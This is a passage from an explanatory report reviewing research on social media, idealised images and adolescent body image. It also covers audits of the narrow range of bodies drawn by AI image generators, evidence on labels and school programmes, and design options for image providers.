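The later steps are closely related. *The association between social comparison in social media, body image concerns* (Bonfanti, Melchiori and colleagues, 2025) combined 83 studies of 55,440 people. Comparing oneself with others on social media correlated at 0.45 with body image concerns and at 0.36 with symptoms of eating disorders, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the questionnaires for these steps overlap. A girl who agrees that she wants to look like a model will probably also say that she wishes she looked like someone else, and researchers may count the first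 answer as internalisation and the second as dissatisfaction.

Anyone who wants to regulate images needs evidence for the first link, between seeing the images and the effects that follow, but that link is much weaker.

### Surveys of adolescents

In *Social Media Use and Body Dissatisfaction in Adolescents*, Vuong, Jarman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,153 pupils at two Melbourne schools how often they used Instagram and Snapchat. Pupils who used them more tended to be more dissatisfied with their bodies, with a correlation of 0.20 for girls and 0.10 for boys. Once the researchers accounted for how far pupils had internalised appearance ideals, social media use no longer predicted dissatisfaction, except among boys who strongly wanted to be muscular.

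This doesn't show that Instagram is harmless. If Instagram harms body image by making adolescents internalise an ideal, holding internalisation constant removes the effect the researchers were looking for. But the result would look the same if adolescents who already held the ideal were more drawn to Instagram. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Associations between time spent with digital media and body image*, Loganathan, Buck and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 3,608 adolescents in nine European countries. Each extra daily hour on a smartphone was associated with a score 0.44 points higher on a 30-point scale of body dissatisfaction, after adjustment for weight, age, family relationships and other factors. The average score was 5.8. Before adjustment the difference was 0.90 points, so the factors adjusted for explained about half of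 the association.

The paper is new, but the answers date from 2013 and 2014, before TikTok existed. The smartphone question covered only watching television programmes, films and music videos, so the paper is weak evidence about selfies and influencers. The girls' average score was 2.9 points higher than the boys', a gap that would correspond to more than six extra hours a day on a phone.

Other surveys have had mixed results. *Social Media and Body Dissatisfaction* (de Vries, Vossen and van der Kolk – van der Boom, 2018) reports that, among 440 Dutch adolescents, those who used social media more were more dissatisfied with their bodies, though less so if they had a good relationship with their mother. AJMC's *Study Challenges Link Between Social Media Use and Body Image* (2025) describes research that found no significant link between total time on social media and adolescents' weight concerns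 or dieting, although an exploratory analysis suggested possible links between weight concerns and Snapchat, Twitter and TikTok.

What adolescents do online may matter more than how long they spend there. *Time Out*, a review of research on adolescents, lists four studies that linked body concerns to social comparison and three that linked them to the effort adolescents put into their appearance and photographs. Two studies of passive browsing found no link to body concerns. This does not fit the proposed path well, because people who browse see plenty of idealised images. Seeing these images may affect only adolescents who compare themselves with others, or unhappy adolescents may compare themselves more, whatever they see.

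The evidence on eating problems has a similar gap. *Association between social media use, social appearance anxiety, and eating disorder risk*, published in October 2026, reports a correlation of 0.22 between adolescents' social media use and their risk of an eating disorder. The direct link disappeared when the researchers included other factors such as anxiety about appearance. This is consistent with social media increasing that anxiety, but also with anxious adolescents using social media more.

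### How much is a correlation of 0.17?

Saiphoo and Vahedi (2019), in *A meta-analytic review of the relationship between social media use*, combined the results of 63 samples. They found that heavier users tended to have a poorer body image, with an average correlation of about 0.17. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other:

0.17² = 0.0289, or about 3%

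Differences in social media use account for about 3% of the variation in body image between people. Other factors, including weight, puberty, family, teasing and errors in the questionnaires, account for the rest. The 3% is a statistical association and may not be an effect of social media.

A correlation of 0.17 can look larger when expressed as numbers of people. If half of a group of 1,000 heavy and 1,000 light social media users were dissatisfied with their bodies, that correlation would mean that 585 of the heavy users were dissatisfied, compared with 415 of the light users. If social media caused that whole difference, it would be a serious public health concern.

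A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. If idealised images made one adolescent in ten much less satisfied with their body and left the others unchanged, the average effect would be small. This is a good reason to look for vulnerable groups, but a small average isn't evidence that such a group exists. Researchers have to identify the group in advance and show that its members respond differently.

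A newer meta-analysis, *Don't feel comfortable in your own skin?* (2025), also found that heavier social media users were more dissatisfied with their bodies. It covered 24,384 people, but their average age was about 20, so many were not adolescents.

### Following the same adolescents over time

Studies that question the same people repeatedly can show whether heavy social media use comes before body dissatisfaction. In *Social media, body image, and the question of causation*, de Valle and colleagues (2021) combined ten such samples with 5,177 participants. Greater social media use was associated with slightly worse body image over time (a correlation of −0.08, with higher scores meaning better body image), accounting for less than 1% of the variation.

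Most of these studies compared heavy users with light users, who may differ in many lasting ways. Kvardova and colleagues compared each adolescent with their own average. They tested whether a girl who spent more time than usual on pictures of attractive bodies was less happy than usual with her own body six months later.

They surveyed 2,500 Czech adolescents aged 11 to 16 in June 2021, and again after six and twelve months. They asked how often the adolescents posted, shared, liked or commented on content about appearance, and how often they saw friends do so. An increase in this activity did not predict greater dissatisfaction six months later. It also did not predict more comparison or internalisation, which was the first step in the proposed path to dissatisfaction.

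Adolescents who were more active in general compared themselves more and internalised ideals more, and those who did so were less happy with their bodies. Yet the more active adolescents were no more dissatisfied than the less active ones.

This is probably the best test of the whole path in adolescents, but it has weaknesses. Only 1,102 of the 2,500 participants remained by the third survey, and those most active with appearance content were more likely to drop out. Most participants were fairly satisfied with their bodies throughout. Surveys six months apart would also miss an effect that lasted a week.

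An earlier study of Australian adolescents found that comparison and internalisation linked image-based social media use to lower body satisfaction six months later. Kvardova and colleagues suspect that its statistical method failed to separate lasting differences between adolescents from changes within each adolescent. If they are right, the Australian result reflects which adolescents use these platforms more than how the platforms affect them.

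### Experiments with idealised images

Experiments deal with this problem by assigning people to images at random. De Valle and colleagues also combined 24 experimental samples, totalling 3,816 participants, in which some people saw idealised social media images and others saw pictures unrelated to appearance. Those who saw the idealised images felt worse about their bodies by 0.61 standard deviations, which means the average person in that group felt worse than about 73% of those who saw the other pictures.

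Idealised images also had a larger effect than other pictures of people's appearance, which suggests that the ideal itself matters, not just the sight of a body. Removing a few extreme results made these effects smaller, but they remained statistically significant. Another meta-analysis, of 48 articles on comparison with people who seem superior on social media, found an effect on body image of 0.31 standard deviations. *The role of the media in body image concerns among women*, an older synthesis of experiments and surveys, found a similar effect of 0.28 on body dissatisfaction.

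Only two of the 43 experiments in a systematic review of idealised and "body positive" social media images involved adolescents, and about 90% of all participants were female. Younger people may react more strongly. *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction* (Groesz, Levine and Murnen, 2002) found that thin models had a larger effect on participants under 19. But it covered an older kind of media, so the result is only a rough guide to social media.

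Harrison and Hefner tested whether digital retouching affects adolescents independently of extreme thinness. They chose models with a range of body sizes and had a professional retoucher edit the photographs, including by slightly narrowing waists. They then randomly assigned 393 adolescents, with an average age of 15.43, to four groups and gave everyone a questionnaire.

| What the group saw | Result |
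|---|---|
| No photographs | Baseline for comparison |
| Unretouched photographs | No significant change |
| Retouched photographs without a label | No significant change |
| Retouched photographs labelled as retouched | More objectified body consciousness and lower physical self-esteem, in both girls and boys |

Objectified body consciousness is close to self-objectification, and physical self-esteem is how highly people rate their own bodies. Both got worse only in the group that knew about the retouching. Perhaps the label made participants look harder at the bodies, or reminded them that even the models needed improving. (The next section considers labels as a remedy.)

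Harrison and Hefner's result for unlabelled photographs is good evidence against a large effect of ordinary retouching, but it can't rule out a small one. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 98 people. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but it would usually miss one of 0.2. Subtle edits to pictures of varied bodies are also a milder test than a feed full of very thin or muscular bodies.

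### Sexualised images and the 2007 task force

Much of the debate about sexualised images goes back to a task force that the American Psychological Association set up in 2005. Its report, APA (2007), defines sexualisation by four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- a person's value comes only from sexual appeal or behaviour;
- a person has to meet a standard that equates narrowly defined attractiveness with being sexy;
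- others treat a person as a thing for sexual use;
- someone inappropriately imposes sexuality on a person.

The second condition also covers many idealised images. The task force counted at least 38 experiments, 32 surveys and 2 interview studies on media ideals of attractiveness and body dissatisfaction, most of which found the expected link. Its examples include "beauty ideal" commercials and fashion magazines. In one experiment, high school girls who watched such commercials became more dissatisfied with their bodies. This evidence is about idealised images and doesn't show that sexualising an image does further harm.

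In the task force's best-known example of self-objectification, college students tried on either a swimsuit or a sweater, alone in a dressing room, and took a maths test while wearing it. The women in swimsuits did worse than the women in sweaters, while men did equally well in both. This suggests that focusing on one's own body can make it harder to concentrate. The students weren't shown any sexualised images, so the experiment didn't test whether looking at them has the same effect.

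The task force acknowledged that most of the research it reviewed concerned women. It argued that the research also applies to girls, first because girls imitate older girls and women, and second because a young woman's attitudes reflect what she saw when she was growing up. The second reason assumes that media has a long-term effect, which is part of what the research was supposed to establish.

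Some sex researchers shared the task force's concern but found its discussion one-sided. They argued that sexualised images are varied and often ambiguous, that their effects are more complicated than the report implied, and that young women have sexual rights as well as risks to avoid. *Sexualization of Girls* (2019), a review of the criticism and of newer studies, concludes that the general findings still hold. It also calls for more research on children and on more diverse groups, which partly concedes the critics' point.

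*Sexualizing Media Use and Self-Objectification* (Karsay, Knoll and Matthes, 2017), the main meta-analysis since then, combines 50 studies of 15,100 people. It finds a correlation of 0.19 between the two, which means that sexualising media use accounts for just under 4% of the variation in self-objectification. The association was stronger for video games and online media than for television. However, self-objectification is a precursor to body dissatisfaction, not a measure of it, and some of the experiments used appearance-focused images that weren't necessarily sexualised.

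Karsay and colleagues found few experiments with adolescents, and their results conflicted. One found no effect of sexualised images on girls, while another found that girls were more susceptible than women. In a third, both boys and girls who played a video game as a sexualised character objectified themselves more.

Skowronski, Busching and Krahé (2021) followed adolescents who played sexualised video games and saw sexualised images on Instagram. Both kinds of exposure predicted that adolescents would later monitor their own bodies more, partly because they had come to value appearance over competence. Because the link was indirect, the study is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than for a large overall effect.

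A picture of a slim woman in a suggestive pose could affect viewers because she is slim, because of the pose, or both. To test whether sexualisation itself does harm, researchers could show adolescents the same adult model, with the same body, in either a sexual or a neutral pose.

### What 24 girls said about Instagram

In *Why don't I look like her?*, Papageorgiou, Fisher and Cross (2022) describe interviews held between 2016 and 2018 with 24 girls aged 14 to 17 in Perth, Australia. The interviewer showed the girls Instagram pictures of four celebrities, including Selena Gomez and Kylie Jenner, and asked what girls their age might think and feel when they saw the pictures.

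The girls described being expected to look a certain way, feeling worse after comparing themselves with others, trying to change their appearance, and seeking approval through likes and comments. They thought pictures of peers did more harm than pictures of celebrities. One 17-year-old said everyone knows a lot of work goes into a celebrity's photo, whereas a picture of someone her own age made her think "that really could be me". Several thought the effect would depend on how a girl already felt about herself.

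The researchers set out to study sexualised images, but the girls' worries about appearance weren't limited to these images. The girls called pictures sexualised because of how much skin they showed rather than the pose. Researchers who sort images by pose may therefore be measuring something adolescents don't notice.

Interviews like these can show that some girls experience the steps in the proposed path and how they understand them. They can also turn up ideas that a questionnaire would miss, such as the special role of peers. They can't show how common these experiences are, especially since only girls who used social media for at least an hour a day could take part. They also can't establish cause, because people often don't know why they feel as they do. The interviewer asked about other girls, partly to spare participants from revealing their own experiences, so some answers may repeat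 what the girls had heard adults say about Instagram.

### The dispute over causation

Mahon and Hevey list several good reasons to think that the published effects are too large. Participants in an experiment may guess its purpose and answer accordingly, especially if they see swimsuit photographs and are then asked about their bodies. In surveys, the same person usually reports both social media use and body image, so a low mood can affect both answers. Many studies report simple correlations without adjusting for other factors, and few researchers publish their study plans in advance.

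Publication bias makes this worse because journals are more likely to publish significant results, and small studies reach significance only when the measured effect is large. The experiments that de Valle and colleagues combined had between 47 and 501 participants, according to *Examining the availability/findability of stimuli employed in social media and body image*. With 47 people in two equal groups, a difference has to be about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant. If several teams run experiments of this size and only the significant results are published, the published effect will be at least 0.6 even if the true effect is 0.2.

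The other side has a good argument about measurement. Hours on a phone are a poor guide to how many idealised images an adolescent sees, and poor measurement usually weakens a correlation. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities. As an invented example, suppose the true correlation is 0.30, the exposure measure has a reliability of 0.4 and the body image questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85:

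0.30 × √(0.4 × 0.85) ≈ 0.17

A correlation of 0.17 could come from a moderate relationship that researchers measured badly. *Appearance-related social media behavior and eating disorder pathology* (September 2026) accepts that the small links between social media and general mental health are open to question, but considers the findings on body dissatisfaction more consistent because surveys, experiments and longitudinal studies all point in the same direction.

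Dissatisfied adolescents may seek out idealised images. This is a problem for both surveys and most studies over time, so agreement between them is less persuasive than it would be if their faults differed. An experiment by Karsay and Matthes, in *Sexually objectifying pop music videos, young women's self-objectification, and selective exposure*, suggests that cause and effect can run both ways. Young women who watched objectifying videos objectified themselves more, which increased their preference for similar material. A cycle like that could produce a correlation larger than the effect of the images alone. But Kvardova and colleagues also tested for reverse effects and found that dissatisfaction didn't predict later activity. Stronger internalisation did, though only between the second and third surveys.

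The experiments are the best evidence that idealised images can cause harm, because random assignment rules out reverse causation. But participants typically see some pictures and answer questions soon afterwards, so the experiments mostly measure short-term effects. Adolescents see such pictures every day for years. Small effects could add up over that time, or adolescents could get used to the pictures and stop reacting.

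The effect of idealised images probably fades for most adolescents. If each exposure lowered body satisfaction by even 0.3 standard deviations and these drops accumulated, heavy users should become much more dissatisfied than light users within a year. The association found in longitudinal studies is far too small for that, although these studies measured exposure so crudely that they could have missed a modest lasting effect. The effect may persist in adolescents who already compare themselves with others a lot.

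### Girls and boys

Girls are more dissatisfied with their bodies than boys in nearly every survey, but that doesn't mean images affect them more. The difference could come from puberty, which tends to move girls away from the thin ideal and boys towards the muscular one, or from comments by family and friends.

The evidence on whether girls react more strongly than boys is inconsistent. Vuong and colleagues found a larger correlation for girls, and Loganathan and colleagues linked television to dissatisfaction in girls but not in boys. The largest survey, *Different Categories of Social Media Use and Their Association With Body Image*, covers 190,892 adolescents in 42 countries. Girls who used social media intensively were more likely than other active users to see themselves as too fat or too thin, while among boys only those with problematic use were. However, Kvardova and colleagues found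 no significant difference between the sexes, and Saiphoo and Vahedi's meta-analysis found effects of similar size for both.

Researchers may also be missing some of the effect on boys. Mahon and Hevey note that boys tend to play down worries about their bodies because of stigma. Many questionnaires were designed with girls in mind. Four of the five questions Loganathan and colleagues used were about feeling fat, fearing weight gain, or judging oneself by weight or shape, and the fifth was about feeling too thin. None was about muscles, so a boy who badly wanted bigger shoulders could have scored close to zero.

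## AI-generated bodies, labels and other remedies

The body image studies described so far mostly used pictures of real people. AI generators could worsen body image if they draw bodies even less ordinary than those already in the media, or if they supply many more pictures of the same kind. Researchers have begun to examine which bodies the generators draw and how adults react to them, but have hardly studied adolescents.

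### The bodies that generators draw

In *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia*, Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish (2026) describe 300 images that their University of Toronto team made with Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. For 120 of them, the team asked only for "a full-body portrait photo image" of a female or a male, according to University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*. Other requests were for athletes. The researchers coded each picture for age and other demographic traits, body fat, muscularity, clothing, facial attractiveness and visible disability. A dash in the table marks a figure that their article omits.

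| | Male images | Female images | Athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 93.3% | 100% | – |
| Lean or thin | 68.4% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| Muscular | 54.2% | – | 93.4% |
| Revealing clothing | – | 87.5% | 100% |

The male and female columns seem to include athletes, which would raise the figures for leanness and muscle. *The 'Ideal' Body According to AI*, a smaller analysis of 48 images from the same three generators, separated athletes from non-athletes. Of the non-athletes, 95.6% had low or very low body fat, but only 37.5% were highly muscular. So when a prompt doesn't ask for an athlete, these generators tend to draw lean people more often than highly muscular ones.

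None of the 300 images showed a larger body, wrinkles, baldness or a visible disability. When something never appears in *n* results, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is 1% here. Thibodeau and colleagues point out that about 27% of Canadians over 15 have a disability, though many disabilities wouldn't show in a photograph.

The University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body* describes the generators as amplifying narrow ideals, which goes further than the evidence. The researchers compared the AI images with each other, not with magazine or Instagram photographs, so they showed that the range of bodies was narrow but not that it was narrower than in existing media.

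The Toronto percentages also describe older systems. OpenAI has since replaced DALL-E in ChatGPT with newer generators such as ChatGPT Images 2.5, and Midjourney and Stability AI have updated their models.

A newer audit suggests that the problem didn't end with those versions. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and with F-Lite, a model from the image company Freepik. Sixty social media users in the UK, aged 20 to 35, rated 1,200 of them. They judged 74% of the people shown to be between 18 and 34, and gave 86.5% one of the three lightest skin tones on a six-tone scale. They also judged 2.4% to be under 18, although the requests were for men, women and non-binary people, not minors.

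Overall, the models followed requests for unflattering features about as well as requests for flattering ones. This suggests that much of the narrowing happens when a request doesn't specify the body. Larger bodies may be an exception. In *The thinness of GenAI*, an audit of 649 images from nine free models, no model drew a fat or disabled person unless the prompt asked for a larger body. The pictures from prompts that did ask for one had more errors and fewer happy faces.

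### Why the range might be so narrow

Training data is the most likely cause. People post their better photographs, advertisers hire models, and a generator learns to associate the word "woman" with the bodies shown with it. This is an inference, because the audits examined the generated images and not the training data.

Developers can narrow the range further when they tune a model to produce pictures that people prefer. Suppose that 60% of a model's pictures of women show a slim woman, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and that raters choose the slim woman over a larger one two times in three. In a common form of this tuning, the odds become

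1.5 × 2^*k*

where *k* is the strength of the tuning. At *k* = 1 the share of slim women rises to 75%, and at *k* = 3 it reaches 92%. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a nearly uniform default, even if nobody at the company wanted one. These numbers are invented, and none of the audits compared the same model before and after tuning, which would be the obvious test.

Thibodeau told University Affairs that the systems learn what is popular with their users and on the wider internet. As people post the generated images, later models learn from them, and the standard narrows again. Her team didn't test this cycle either. It is plausible, but developers could interrupt it because they choose their training data.

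A better-documented cause is the "negative prompt", a list of things that some image generators let users exclude from a picture. Freepik's suggested list for F-Lite sensibly includes extra limbs, but also "disfigured face" and "distorted proportions". Dinkar and colleagues found a list for another model that included "ugly". A user who copies such a list is asking for conventional beauty, perhaps without noticing.

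### Experiments with AI-generated influencers

In *Filtering Trust* (2026), researchers showed 296 women ten Instagram pictures of female content creators and told only a randomly chosen group that the pictures were AI-generated. Body satisfaction fell in both groups on both measures, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, though the informed women lost more trust in technology.

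The fall is hard to interpret because every participant saw pictures of AI-generated women. Each participant answered questions about her body, rated ten pictures and then answered the questions again. That routine might lower some scores whatever the pictures showed. A group that rated landscapes would have shown how much of the fall was due to the pictures, and a group that saw real influencers would have shown whether AI made any difference.

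The result for labels is also less clear than it looks. On one measure, the p-value for the difference between the groups was 0.117. If the observed difference is *d*, a p-value of that size implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly

*d* ± 1.25*d*, or from −0.25*d* to 2.25*d*

The true effect of telling people could be more than twice what the researchers observed, or slightly in the opposite direction. Informed women in the experiment still felt worse afterwards, but the information may have changed how much worse they felt.

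*Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Pepperdine University researchers randomly assigned 303 American women to see AI-generated influencers, human influencers, or houses and rooms without people. The researchers had matched each AI figure to a real woman with similar colouring, pose and amount of visible skin. Both kinds of influencer left women modestly more dissatisfied with their bodies than the houses and rooms did. Neither kind changed women's interest in cosmetic surgery or how they felt about their faces.

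This is good evidence that AI-generated bodies can have the same sort of short-term effect as real ones. But matching the pictures removed one of the differences that might matter most. If AI fills a feed with thinner or more muscular bodies than human influencers have, an experiment with matched bodies can't measure the resulting harm. The control pictures also contained no people, so part of the effect may come from seeing any woman, ideal or not.

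Other results are mixed. Dolan also describes a 2023 experiment in which human influencers caused more appearance anxiety than virtual ones, though it used only one influencer of each kind and told participants which was computer-generated. Kaplan (2025), in *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students*, found no significant effect among 125 women who each saw either AI or ordinary pictures, of either celebrities or travel. With about 31 women per group, comparing two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

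The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports more dramatic results from an experiment with women aged 18 to 31. Those who saw idealised AI-generated bodies quickly became less satisfied with themselves, while those who saw varied AI-generated bodies felt better, even though a label identified the pictures as AI-generated. Okaz names neither the researchers nor the journal, so the claim is hard to check. The two sets of pictures also showed different activities. The women with idealised bodies were exercising, while the women with varied bodies were cooking or painting, which may draw less attention to the body.

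### Children, adolescents and pictures of oneself

All of these experiments whose participants are known used adults, mostly or entirely women. In *Adolescent Health and Generative AI*, Nagata, Memon and colleagues wrote that there was little or no empirical evidence on how generative AI affects adolescents' health. They thought comparison with unattainable bodies could harm body image, but that a teenager who enhanced a selfie might also feel better about it.

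The closest study involves younger children. López López, Jiménez Arriaga and Miranda García (2026), in *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development*, surveyed 302 Mexican children aged 6 to 12 who used apps with AI filters, avatars or face editing. Children who scored higher for use of these apps tended to be less satisfied with their bodies (a correlation of −0.42).

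That is far stronger than the correlation of about 0.17 in Saiphoo and Vahedi's meta-analysis of social media, and there are reasons to distrust it. The score for "exposure" included how much children liked and identified with their altered image, so it measured feelings about appearance as well as use. The researchers didn't record weight, puberty, family income or total screen time. The study was a single survey, so it can't establish cause, despite the word "impact" in its title.

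Altered self-portraits deserve more research because an AI edit can show a girl what she would look like with a narrower waist, whereas a fashion photograph in a magazine shows a stranger. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a review of eight studies of AI and augmented-reality self-images, links idealised versions to distress about appearance, and true-to-life ones to neutral or protective results. Eight studies with varied methods are weak evidence for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits what the girls interviewed in Perth said about pictures of their peers.

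### Labels

In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labelling an AI-generated picture reduced belief in its implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is useful when the picture shows an event that never happened, but an idealised body can make someone feel inadequate even if they don't believe in it in the same way. Brooke Bennett, a body-image researcher, suggests one reason in Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026): a viewer may know that a woman is artificial and still fear that "people are going to expect me to look like that too".

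The evidence on retouching labels is no more encouraging. A 2022 review cited by Dolan concluded that simple disclaimers don't reliably protect women's body satisfaction, and in Harrison and Hefner's experiment the adolescents who saw labelled pictures fared worst. *Illegally beautiful?* (2025), an experiment with 480 people, offers the strongest support for labels. Disclosing that an influencer's picture had been manipulated reduced trust, which made people more alert to persuasion and less inclined to compare their bodies. This is an indirect effect on comparison, not a direct improvement in body satisfaction.

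Labelling is also inconsistent. Axios found many AI-generated influencers and "body transformations" without labels. Meta labels ordinary AI posts when users identify them or its own systems detect them, and TikTok encourages creators to label theirs. Incomplete labelling might mislead viewers into assuming that unlabelled bodies are real. Labelling AI-generated people is worthwhile, mainly for the sake of honesty, but companies shouldn't count it as protection for adolescents' body image.

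### Showing the unedited picture as well

Some influencers post an idealised picture next to an unedited one. Dolan mentions an experiment in which this pairing, together with a disclaimer, made young women less accepting of thin ideals and of cosmetic surgery for social reasons. Unlike a line of text, the unedited picture shows viewers a realistic body.

A newer experiment is harder to interpret. In *The "ideal versus real" social media posts increase female adults' body appreciation* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 265 women, with an average age of about 21, to see either paired or purely idealised posts. Body appreciation rose after the paired posts, as the researchers had expected, but it also rose slightly after the idealised ones.

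That second result more likely comes from answering the same questions twice than from idealised pictures being mildly good for women, which would contradict most other experiments. Scores in both groups fell in *Filtering Trust* and rose here, and neither experiment had a group that saw neutral pictures. The useful figure is therefore the gap between the paired and idealised groups, not the rise in either one.

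Pairing is also limited in practice because it needs an unedited original, which exists for an edited photograph of a real person but not for an invented influencer. A second generated picture with a softer stomach would be just as fictional.

### Lessons in school

The SoMe programme is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on adolescents in a large randomised trial. It consists of four 50-minute lessons about advertising, celebrity posts, friends' pictures and how pupils present themselves online. Gordon, Jarman and colleagues (2021), in *Outcomes of a Cluster Randomized Controlled Trial of the SoMe Social Media*, followed 892 pupils aged 11 to 15 at eight Australian schools. Whole year groups took either SoMe or their usual lessons. Pupils answered questionnaires before the programme, a week after it, and six and twelve months after the first questionnaire.

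SoMe didn't improve body dissatisfaction, dieting, self-esteem, depression, internalisation or comparison for the pupils as a whole. When the researchers analysed girls and boys separately, they found five significant differences between the SoMe and control groups.

| | Outcome, compared with usual lessons | When | Size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | Less dieting | 6 months | 0.24 |
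| Girls | Smaller rise in depressive symptoms | 6 months | 0.22 |
| Boys | Higher self-esteem | 6 months | 0.29 |
| Boys | Smaller fall in dieting | 12 months | 0.23 |
| Boys | Greater drive for muscularity | 12 months | 0.29 |

Two of the five are adverse, and neither of the girls' gains lasted to twelve months. Some may also be due to chance. The researchers ran 54 tests, covering nine outcomes at three times for each sex. If the programme had no effect, about 2.7 of these tests (54 × 0.05) would be significant by chance. Gordon and colleagues wondered whether examples of muscular bodies in the lessons had encouraged boys to compare themselves, though they thought a large effect unlikely because boys see such pictures everywhere.

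Other programmes have done better over shorter periods. Gordon and colleagues cite Digital Bodies, a single lesson in Britain. Adolescents who took it still had higher body satisfaction eight weeks later. But pupils who learn that a picture is edited may still want the body in it. The SoMe lessons all took place before image generators were in common use, and adding a unit on AI would probably leave the same problem. Schools that adopt such a programme should measure its results for boys and girls separately, because SoMe had some adverse results.

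### More varied pictures

The evidence for changing the pictures themselves is more promising. *Fitspiration images harm body image* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes an experiment in which body-positive posts, which celebrate bodies outside the usual ideal, led to better body image than fitness inspiration did, for men as well as women. PsyPost's *Exposure to diverse male body types in ads makes men less worried* reports a similar result from an experiment with 363 Belgian and Irish men.

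Varied bodies don't help everyone equally. Heerey (2026), in *The impact of appearance-focussed social media and self-objectification on mood*, showed 323 women and feminine-identifying people a series of TikTok videos. Those who already tended to judge themselves by their looks did so more after both body-positive videos and videos promoting thinness, but with the body-positive videos, this increase was associated with a better mood. Praising a larger body still draws viewers' attention to bodies, so showing varied people doing everyday things, such as cooking or waiting for a bus, may be better than celebrating their shape.

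These are short-term experiments with adults, and most used social media posts or advertisements, not AI images. They justify trying more varied defaults in image generators, but they don't show how much difference this would make to a 14-year-old.

### Why a filter for sexual content misses the problem

A picture of a fully dressed woman with an impossibly small waist breaks no law and should pass every sexual-content check described earlier. Her proportions may be the only problem with it, and filters for sexual content aren't designed to judge those.

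Removing sexual images from the training data doesn't solve this either. Freepik trained F-Lite only on pictures marked safe for work, yet Dinkar and colleagues found no significant difference between its images and those of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Raters placed 22% of the two models' images in the more sexualised half of a six-point scale. Better filtering might reduce that percentage but still leave everyone in the remaining images young and slim.

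Sexualisation and body ideals can also have separate effects. PsyPost's *Sexualized body positive content boosts young women's body satisfaction* describes a study in which young Italian women saw sexualised pictures of either conventional or more varied bodies. The pictures of varied bodies improved the women's body satisfaction, but a filter for sexualised content would have treated both sets alike.

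A strict filter could narrow the range of bodies shown. The nine models in *The thinness of GenAI* sometimes produced pictures that broke the models' own content rules when the prompt asked for a larger body. If a provider responds only by blocking those pictures, people who ask for larger bodies will get more refusals, and the thin default will remain.

### What a provider could do

Using a classifier to detect and block unrealistic bodies would be a mistake. Some real people are very thin, very muscular or unusually proportioned because of genetics, illness or years of training, and a service that rejected their photographs as unrealistic would insult the people it was supposed to help. The provider would also have to decide what a normal waist looks like, which is much the same judgement that causes the problem now.

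Changing the defaults avoids this. When someone asks for "a woman at a bus stop", the generator could vary age, size and visible disability from one picture to the next. When someone asks for a slim woman, a bodybuilder or a particular historical figure, it should draw what they asked for. Nobody has to assess a real person's body. The provider would also need to correct the extra errors in pictures of larger people, since a varied default full of distorted faces would be worse than leaving the default unchanged.

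Edits need a different rule: the generator should leave the body alone unless the user asks for a change. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes an edit that also altered her face. One anecdote can't show how common this is, but a developer could easily measure it by requesting new backgrounds for a few thousand portraits of consenting adults and checking whether jaws, skin or waists had changed. Providers compete on faithful edits, so they have a commercial reason to prevent unrequested changes.

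Deliberate slimming is harder to address. An Axios reporter asked ChatGPT to make her look thinner in a photograph, and the result showed no obvious sign of editing. An adult may reasonably want such an edit, and a ban would be intrusive. For minors' accounts, a provider could at least avoid suggesting slimming or offering it as a one-tap option. This rule depends on the account holder's age, so software wouldn't have to judge the body in the picture.

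Providers could also remove words such as "ugly" from the negative prompts they recommend, and run a fixed set of neutral requests on each new version before release. Publishing counts of the people in the resulting images by apparent age, body size and disability would take little effort. Outside researchers could then see whether a new version's images were more or less varied while people were still using it, rather than years later, as with DALL-E.
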